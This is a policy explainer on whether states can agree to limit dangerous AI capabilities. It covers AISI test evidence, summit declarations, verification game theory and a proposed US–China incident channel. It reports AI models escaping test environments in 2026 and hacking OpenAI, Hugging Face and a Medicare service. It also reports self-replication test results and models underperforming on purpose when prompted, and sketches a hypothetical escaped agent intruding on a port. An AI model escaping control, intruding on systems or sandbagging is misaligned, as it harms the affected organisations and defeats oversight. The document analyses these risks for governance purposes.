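# Can countries agree to limit the most dangerous AI capabilities? Britain, its allies and the problem of verification

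## What an agreement would limit, and what "achievable" means

Under an international agreement on dangerous AI capabilities, states would accept limits on what AI developers on their territory may build, release or do. No treaty in force in December 2026 limits how capable an AI model may be, though governments have signed several declarations since 2023. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability at the time. Discussion focuses mainly on four abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out large-scale cyberattacks, escaping human control, and automating AI research.

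### The dangerous capabilities

Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models and studies their risks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes an experiment in which people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that odds ratio would imply that about one in three of the AI group did. Someone would still have to carry out the protocol in a laboratory, though AISI also found models up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

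The evidence on cyberattack is more recent and more direct. AISI builds "cyber ranges", mock computer networks for a model to attack. Its hardest, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke through it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model had first completed an easier range, which imitates a small and weakly defended company, only in April. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. That distinction matters less to a state, or to a thief with a copy of the model, since either could remove the safeguards. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a post titled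 *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

Escape from human control is harder to picture. The fear is that a very capable system will pursue goals nobody intended and that nobody will be able to switch it off. One skill it would need is self-replication, or copying itself onto other computers across the internet. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. It adds that the tests were simplified, and that a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the wild or would try to. At the end of 2025 AISI had seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate.

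Automated AI research harms nobody directly. It is on the list because faster research could bring cyber and biological capabilities sooner, and leave less time to measure them and build safeguards, as AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026 explains. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose ideas. Better models do more of this work, and the work produces better models. If this loop no longer needed humans, the result would be recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code shipped is a poor proxy for scientific progress, though, and Anthropic does not claim that the loop can run without humans.

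Until this year, a minister could treat most of this as laboratory evidence. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of the environment where the company was running them and hacked OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations in the same month. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the bounds of their safety tests. Dylan Welch listed these incidents in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* on 23 September, the week Xi Jinping made the first state visit by a Chinese leader to the United States since 2015. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump rejected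 the idea and wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Why one country cannot protect itself alone

A country that regulates its own laboratories strictly is still exposed to AI developed elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or that could escape control. If only one state makes sure that its developers prevent this, it faces the same hazard from other states' models and has also weakened its own industry. Open-weight models make the problem harder, because anyone can download the numbers that make up such a model and run a copy, and no government can recall the copies afterwards.

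So it matters who is near the frontier. In December 2026 the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

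The gap can be wider for particular dangers. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag in hacking skills than Raschka found in general. AISI's cyber comparison, which used slightly older models, gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. None of these figures includes models that companies keep private, so the true frontier is probably further ahead. As a rough guide, if only the United States held back, a comparable model would be free to download after some months, perhaps half a year. The delay could be longer if the followers depend on copying the leaders, but nobody has measured how much they do.

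Britain can test frontier AI models and bring countries together, but it has no frontier developer of its own. Britain's AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American parent company. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it for an agreement on AI safety, the Manchester Compact. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House article, thinks Britain can lead this way but needs the support of the United States and China.

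### What can be limited, and in what legal form

"Limiting AI" covers at least five different kinds of rule, and each has its own way of failing.

| What the rule limits | An example | What could slip past it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model | No training run above a fixed number of operations | Better algorithms that reach the same ability with less computing |
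| A measured capability | No further development of a model that passes a set mark on a weapons test | An ability the test misses, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
| Release | No public access, or no open weights, until the developer has dealt with the risks that tests reveal | Use inside the company or the state; theft of the weights |
| Use | No AI agents for attacks on power grids or hospitals | Small operations, which need few chips |
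| Research | No work on systems that design their successors without human direction | Small experiments that look like ordinary programming |

AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted, though at the end of 2025 it had no evidence that they did so unprompted.

Several of these rules would require similar checks. Baker and colleagues argue that if negotiators can express a rule as a measurable property of models, data or code, most of the work of checking it is the same: establish which models, data and code a developer really used, and run the agreed tests on them. Their analysis covers only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, which includes training a frontier model and deploying it to a mass market. It leaves out much of what the last two rows of the table cover, and they concede that a frontier model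 may not need to run at scale to be dangerous.

The legal form is a separate choice. The lightest is a declaration, in which governments state shared concerns and principles. A technical standard sets out how to do something, for example how to run a biological test so that two laboratories get comparable results, and it can spread through contracts and regulation without states promising each other anything. A political commitment is a promise to take particular actions, but no court will enforce it. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out roughly this kind of commitment, in which the two governments undertake to share information on frontier risks, work together on technical standards and explore joint evaluations. A binding treaty creates obligations under international law and is the only one of the four that most people would call arms control.

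Treaties are also the hardest agreements to reach, especially in the United States. The Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, which means 67 votes if all 100 attend. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs substantial support from both. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. A president can make some international agreements without a Senate vote, but only by using powers the president already has, and strict limits on private AI companies would probably need an act of Congress. Britain's procedure is easier. Ministers lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and they can ratify it unless the Commons or the Lords objects. Only the Commons can keep blocking it.

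### Why rivals race, and when a state keeps its word

Two rival states may fail to agree on limits even if both fear the same catastrophe. Game theorists illustrate this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state chooses between restraint and racing, and scores the outcomes from 0 to 4. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3.

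Under those scores, a state gains by racing while its rival holds back. A government that took loss of control seriously might value racing alone less, since the country that built an uncontrolled system could be its first victim. If it valued racing alone at only 2 and the other scores stayed the same, it would do best to hold back whenever its rival did. The remaining problem would be trust, because a state would do better by holding back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. Good verification might be enough by itself in this second game, but in the first a state still gains by cheating unless somebody punishes it. Which game the United States and China are playing depends largely on what their leaders believe about the technology, and Trump's remark about winning fits the first much better. Baker and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that lawmakers in both countries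 were backing away from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind.

Now suppose the two have signed, and one of them considers cheating. Let G be what it gains if nobody finds out, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance of detection. It expects to gain (1−p)G and to lose pL, so it complies when

pL > (1−p)G, which is the same as p > G/(G+L).

With G = 10 and L = 20, p must exceed 10/30, or one third, to deter cheating. If the chance of detection is one quarter, cheating is worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, and the state cheats. If it is one half, cheating is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and the state complies. Inspectors do not need to be perfect, but they need a higher chance of detecting cheating when the gain from it is larger. If leaders believe that a secret lead in AI would be decisive and put G at 100, with the same penalty, the chance of detection must exceed five sixths.

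The weakest check determines p because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a cheat will choose the route on which detection is least likely. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations in the data centres they know about but only 20% in hidden ones. A cheat would then use the hidden ones, so p would be 20%, which is too low in the example above.

The model leaves out a lot, most seriously time. A 10% chance of detection each year adds up to about 34% over four years, just above the threshold, but by then the cheat may already have the AI model it wanted, and being caught does not take it away. L is also uncertain because it depends on other states being willing to impose a penalty. If they would do so only half the time, the expected loss falls to 10 and the required p rises to one half. Inspectors can also raise false alarms, which punish honest states and reduce support for the agreement.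 Finally, the model assumes that each state acts as a single decision-maker, but a company or a military programme may cheat without the knowledge of the ministry that signed.

### Four tests

When someone calls an agreement achievable, they may mean any of four things, and a proposal can pass one test and fail the next.

Whether an agreement can be signed depends on countries' interests, their domestic politics and the agreement's legal form. A declaration needs a few willing leaders, whereas a treaty needs the support of 67 senators in the United States.

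One question is whether an agreement could be verified, meaning whether each party could have justified confidence that the others were keeping the rules. For AI, verification would involve some mixture of devices on or near the chips, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Much of the hardware needed does not yet exist in a form that rivals would trust.

Enforcing an agreement means punishing violations as well as detecting them, and these are separate tasks. In the nuclear field, as Baker and colleagues note, the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for violations and refers them to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. The United States and China can both veto action there, so the same arrangement for AI would be weakest against the two countries that matter most.

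A rule can pass the first three tests and still fail the fourth, which is whether it would reduce the danger. Even if inspectors proved that every model in the world used less than the permitted amount of training compute, somebody would still have to show that a model under the limit could not help a novice make a virus.

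## What governments have signed so far, from Bletchley to the G20 ministers

Since November 2023 governments have signed one international treaty on AI, which has not yet come into force, and a series of declarations with no legal effect. Defenders of the declarations argue that they build a common understanding of the danger and create institutions that could one day administer stricter rules. Sceptics say so many governments signed only because the texts required so little of them. A 2024 promise that AI companies would publish safety frameworks is specific enough to help decide between these views.

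### Bletchley and Seoul

The first AI Safety Summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union took part, including the United States and China. New Zealand added its name to the declaration in October 2024. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and recognised that developers might fail to control their systems.

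The signatories promised much less than this diagnosis might suggest. They resolved to cooperate, to support an international network of safety research and to keep talking. They also undertook to identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a short document. Each country remained free to write its own policies, and the document contains no threshold, deadline for action or duty to report.

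A smaller group went a little further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that agreed that it was important for governments and developers to work together on testing. China had signed the summit's declaration alongside the United States but was not part of this more practical agreement.

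The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific language on dangerous capabilities. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which says a model could pose "severe risks" if it could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. These examples don't include cyberattack, which had worried the governments at Bletchley, and neither the Bletchley declaration nor the Seoul statement mentions automated AI research.

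The ministers also planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe if developers took no precautions, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. Agreed thresholds would have been a first step towards a limit, because a limit must specify what developers may not exceed. The Paris summit ended without agreement on any thresholds.

China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Beijing may have stayed out because the text had become specific, but its absence is weak evidence of an objection, since Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley and are missing from the Seoul list.

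The strictest promises in Seoul came from companies. The UK government announced that 16 had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later. Under the main terms, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), signatories promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain what they will do if a model reaches them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk back down. No government accepted a comparable limit at Bletchley or Seoul, but the companies' commitments are voluntary and each company chooses its own thresholds.

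### The one binding treaty

A legally binding treaty followed on 5 September, when the Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Several countries outside Europe helped draft the convention.

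The convention sets out what its parties "shall" do, while the Bletchley signatories "resolve" and "encourage". Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, tests before first use. People must be able to complain to an authority if a system violates their rights. Each party must also set up independent oversight of its own compliance, and report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. The article closest to a prohibition requires each party to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but lets each party decide which uses are serious enough to need one.

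The exclusions matter more for dangerous capabilities. National defence is outside the convention altogether. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion may be the most important, because a company can train a frontier model and use it internally for months before releasing it, and most automated AI research would happen in that period.

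Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubted that anyone could enforce them. The text partly supports that doubt, since parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, no court can compel them, and a party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

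Even this treaty has not taken effect. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, showed 21 signatories in late October 2026 and one ratification, by the EU that May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members, and the convention would take effect about three months later. Britain and the United States signed on the first day, but neither had ratified. Only Council members, the EU and states that took part in the drafting may sign. Any other country, including China, can join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and every party must agree to the invitation.

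### Paris, Delhi and the United Nations

France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and moved its emphasis from safety towards investment and public benefit. In February 2025 about 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice-President JD Vance had told the summit that regulation could paralyse the technology. The British government, by contrast, thought the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security.

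The United States had signed at Seoul and China had not, but in Paris they switched positions, partly because Trump had replaced Biden three weeks earlier. Britain's refusal is harder to interpret. By refusing to sign a statement it considered too weak, Britain was defending the purpose of the Bletchley process, but it was also standing apart from France, Germany and most of its other partners in that process.

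India hosted the next summit in Delhi in February 2026, which focused mainly on access and development. More than 80 countries and international organisations, this time including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a voluntary declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. But Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

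In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue is open to every member state, so it can include more countries than the invitation-only summits. But the panel can only advise and the dialogue can only host discussion, so neither can bind a state. Both also exclude military matters, which are the largest exclusion in the Council of Europe's convention too. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

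China supports a central role for the UN, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also called for a world AI cooperation organisation, which China suggested basing in the city. Chinese officials have presented it largely as a way to share the technology with developing countries and give them a voice in the rules. Such a body could in principle host talks on dangerous capabilities, but China did not promote it mainly as a way to limit the most advanced models. Brookings assessed the following year's meetings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue on 23 July. The US and China now have to agree on a forum before they can discuss a limit, and Washington objects to new global institutions whoever proposes them.

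### Chapel Hill

The United States made that objection again as president of the G20 in 2026. Before innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official told Reuters that Washington would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, points out that this was a request about procedure, since the United States offered no rules of its own and asked other countries not to create bodies that could write any. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety.

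The guest list favoured the American position. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Tom Brown of Anthropic among the speakers expected in person, with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appearing by video. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told ministers that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI and that he opposed a new regulator. Chinese representatives were in the audience.

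Washington had not settled the question at home, though. Curi reports that the White House had finalised, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment. Officials were also debating an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. So the administration was asking other countries to forgo something it was considering for itself. In the same week, as Stan notes, the chair of the Financial Stability Board warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, closely resembles what Washington was asking countries not to build for AI.

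The G20 innovation ministers' statement of 2 September covers innovation policy, AI in public services, workforce skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. Ministers leave policy to each government and ask members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", but leave room for talks between countries. They also affirm that consumers will choose between AI models "through free market competition". The word "safety" appears once, in a list of the kinds of data that AI could help trading partners compare. The statement does not address frontier models, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

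A companion text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), contains the guidance on regulation. Members "aim to" use existing rules for each sector where they can and confine new rules to novel problems that current law cannot adequately address. When considering a rule, they should also weigh what society loses by adopting a technology late or not at all. International cooperation should be voluntary.

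Washington got most of what it wanted, but less than some of the coverage suggested. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) described the result as a call to refrain from regulations that would hinder innovation. The ministers' wording is softer. They observe that outdated or inflexible approaches can "unintentionally restrict innovation", and their statement does not rule out a new oversight body. A government that wanted frontier rules could argue that a model able to help a novice make a virus is the kind of novel problem the principles leave open. The statement also encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI", which describes much of what Britain's AISI does. Canada and like-minded delegations may have influenced the several references to trust and the one to protecting people from risks, but a consensus text does not show who asked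 for what.

The consensus seems to have been real. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all 20 countries had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted only part of a separate statement by the finance ministers, because of passages on trade imbalances and debt, so it presumably found nothing in the AI text worth opposing. The EU could accept the AI text with its AI Act already in force, since the text repeatedly defers to "applicable legal frameworks". Governments could all sign without changing anything, whether they had strict AI laws or hardly any.

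Stan argues that G20 language still matters because governments cite it when they act at home. If so, the clause on sovereignty will be awkward for Britain when it asks members to agree to its Manchester Compact, because any member that dislikes the Compact can quote the clause, which Britain accepted in Chapel Hill.

### Have the declarations achieved anything?

If governments attract more signatories by leaving out substantive commitments, the texts that both the United States and China have signed should mostly be those that require the least of them.

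| Text | United States | China | Britain | Most specific undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Support shared research on frontier safety |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not join | Signed | Aim for proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory | Signed, not ratified | Manage risks to human rights, with exclusions for defence and security |
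| Paris, 2025 | Declined | Signed | Declined | General principles on access and sustainability |
| Delhi, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary cooperation |
| Chapel Hill, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Draw on shared principles when making national policy |

The table mostly fits the sceptics' view. The United States and China both backed the texts from Bletchley, Delhi and Chapel Hill, but only the United States signed up to the Seoul thresholds and the convention. Paris is an exception, because two governments refused a statement that asked for little. The change of American government after Seoul and Vilnius could also explain much of the pattern. Six texts are too few to separate the effect of that election from the effect of what the texts say.

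Defenders of the summits can credit them with a scientific report and several national safety institutes. The Bletchley summit led to an international report on AI risks. Ministers in Seoul welcomed an interim version, and the latest full edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Britain launched its own institute around the time of the first summit, and by May 2024, according to the UK government, the United States, Japan and Singapore had opened safety institutes too. These are useful foundations, because the report gives governments evidence that none of them has to accept from a rival, and the institutes have staff who know how to test a model. But the report sets no limits on AI, and an institute without legal powers cannot stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests.

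The companies' promise can be tested more exactly, because anyone can check whether a document is on a website. In Seoul they agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, the deadline given in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, counts 12 companies with published policies out of the 20 that eventually signed. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories with nothing published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

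Sixty per cent is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty attached, especially as the 12 include most of the leading American developers. The Seoul summit was not responsible for all of it, because METR notes that several companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, before any summit asked them to. The summit probably had more effect on the slower companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update that November, found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks during 2025. The most important gap for an agreement between rivals is that none of the three Chinese companies that signed had published a framework.

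Publishing a framework is also the easy part of the promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, drawing on practice in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. The 2025 update also cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, a weakness that undermines any limit on release.

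The best argument for the Seoul promise is that these voluntary frameworks can become part of a legal duty. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly build them into reporting requirements. But this depends on a national legislature being willing to act, and the law binds only the companies within its jurisdiction. The vagueness is a bigger problem between rival states, because a government cannot safely hold back in return for a promise if it cannot tell whether the other side has broken it.

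## The incident channel between the United States and China

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. Their governments set up a dialogue on the technology and promised a channel for reporting incidents, but neither measure restricts what developers may build or release. The closest thing to a limit is a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, and only the American side has announced it.

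### What each government says it agreed

After the Beijing summit, China's foreign ministry said that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held such talks in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, officials discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade talks, as China Media Group reported in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). That may be why the main American voice on the subject has been Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rather than a Pentagon official.

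After the September summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a planned channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's eight-point list, in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), includes both but calls the technology AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The difference is probably harmless, because Trump uses the phrase for AI in general. But an official who took it literally might decide that an incident involving an ordinary hacking agent did not need to be reported.

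The accounts of Shenzhen differ more seriously. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he also gave a narrower version, which covered only "major" military operations. That version might exclude a cyber intrusion or a single drone strike that the first would cover.

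In China's readout, which Yang and Wang (2026) reported in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI security risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. The readout does not mention military decisions. It mentions an action plan, but that plan covers the whole relationship.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
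| Next session | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI incidents |
| Expected agenda | Testing before release, human judgment, incident alerts | Risks and benefits |
| Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control |

Bessent may still be right, since governments often leave things out of their readouts. But it is hard to hold China to a promise it has not acknowledged. When Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the commitment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new pledge will work.

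It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had announced a date. Neither government described a session of the dialogue in its account of the Shenzhen meeting, and neither seems to have published results by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the session.

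### What the channel would need

An incident channel lets one government tell another about an event that the other might misread or need to contain. With AI, a company would usually be the first to notice that its model had done something serious. It would tell its own government, which would decide whether the event was one it had promised to report. If it was, an official would send a message that the recipient could authenticate to a known office in the other country. The recipient would acknowledge the message, check its own systems and follow any steps the two sides had agreed. A useful message would identify which computers the model had acted from, when it had started, what it had accessed or changed, and whether anyone had stopped it.

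EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to notify each other quickly of serious incidents involving their models. But neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what the recipient of a notice should do next.

Officials may have settled some of this in private, and they have good reasons to keep operational details secret. The definition of an incident is harder to keep secret, because companies need to know what to report. If the reporting threshold is too low, real warnings will get lost among routine malfunctions, and if it is too high, warnings will arrive after the damage. Open-weight models add another difficulty. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American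 hospital, Beijing might know less about the incident than Washington did.

Who staffs the channel affects how quickly a message is understood and how it is interpreted. A finance ministry is unlikely to have people on duty at three in the morning who can read an intrusion log. A military command centre would have them, but its officers might treat a company's mistake as a military matter. China's September list mentions a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, and nobody has said publicly which channel would handle an AI agent found on a military network.

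### An accident or an attack?

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and a configuration error connects the test to the internet. The agent enters the network of a Chinese port, collects passwords and starts to reach the computers that control the cranes. American models escaped from tests in roughly this way in the summer of 2026. The port's security staff see connections from rented American servers and an intruder that works faster than any human team. They cannot see the agent's instructions, and an intelligence agency preparing to sabotage the port might leave much the same traces.

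Say that Chinese analysts start with odds of three to one that the intrusion is deliberate, which is a probability of 75%. Washington sends a short message saying that it was an accident. The analysts should multiply their odds by the chance of getting that message after an attack, divided by the chance of getting it after an accident. If Washington would send it after 80% of accidents, but also as a cover story after 40% of attacks, the new odds are

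3 × 0.40/0.80 = 1.5,

or a 60% probability of an attack. The message has helped, though not by much.

Now suppose the message includes the server addresses, the agent's logs and evidence that the company has shut the agent down. A real attacker would rarely disclose this much. If it did so in only 5% of attacks, the odds of an attack fall to 3 × 0.05/0.80, or about 0.19, and the probability to about 16%. Most of the channel's value therefore depends on what the two sides agree to include in a message.

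The absence of a warning is also evidence. If the analysts expect a detailed warning after 80% of accidents and receive none, their odds of an attack rise from 3 to 3 × 0.95/0.20, or about 14, which is a probability of 93%. But Washington may be silent because the company has not noticed the accident or has not told anyone. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. Australia is a close American ally, but its government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

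If companies were so slow that Washington could warn Beijing after only 20% of accidents, and the analysts knew this, silence would raise their estimate only to 78%, and the channel would be nearly useless. The channel would be dangerous if Beijing expected prompt warnings and American companies did not provide them, because a mistake would then be more likely than with no channel.

These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and how to respond, so either could misread a technical event as an attack. Sharing the logs that would convince Beijing might also expose a software flaw that American agencies want to keep secret, or show how capable an unreleased model is. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited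 technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details, but warns that distrust could obstruct even those.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

LaRoche compares the channel with the Cold War links between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which carried teleprinter messages rather than phone calls. An annex specified the cable route, equipment and encryption, and operators sent test messages around the clock.

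Lyndon Johnson used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, he told Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was entering the war.

The 1963 hotline agreement did not define what either side had to report. A second agreement, in 1971, required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless, and either side could ask the other for information. The AI channel currently resembles the 1963 agreement without its technical annex. A counterpart to the 1971 agreement would require a government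 to report the escape of an AI agent belonging to one of its companies, have the agent shut down and answer the other government's questions.

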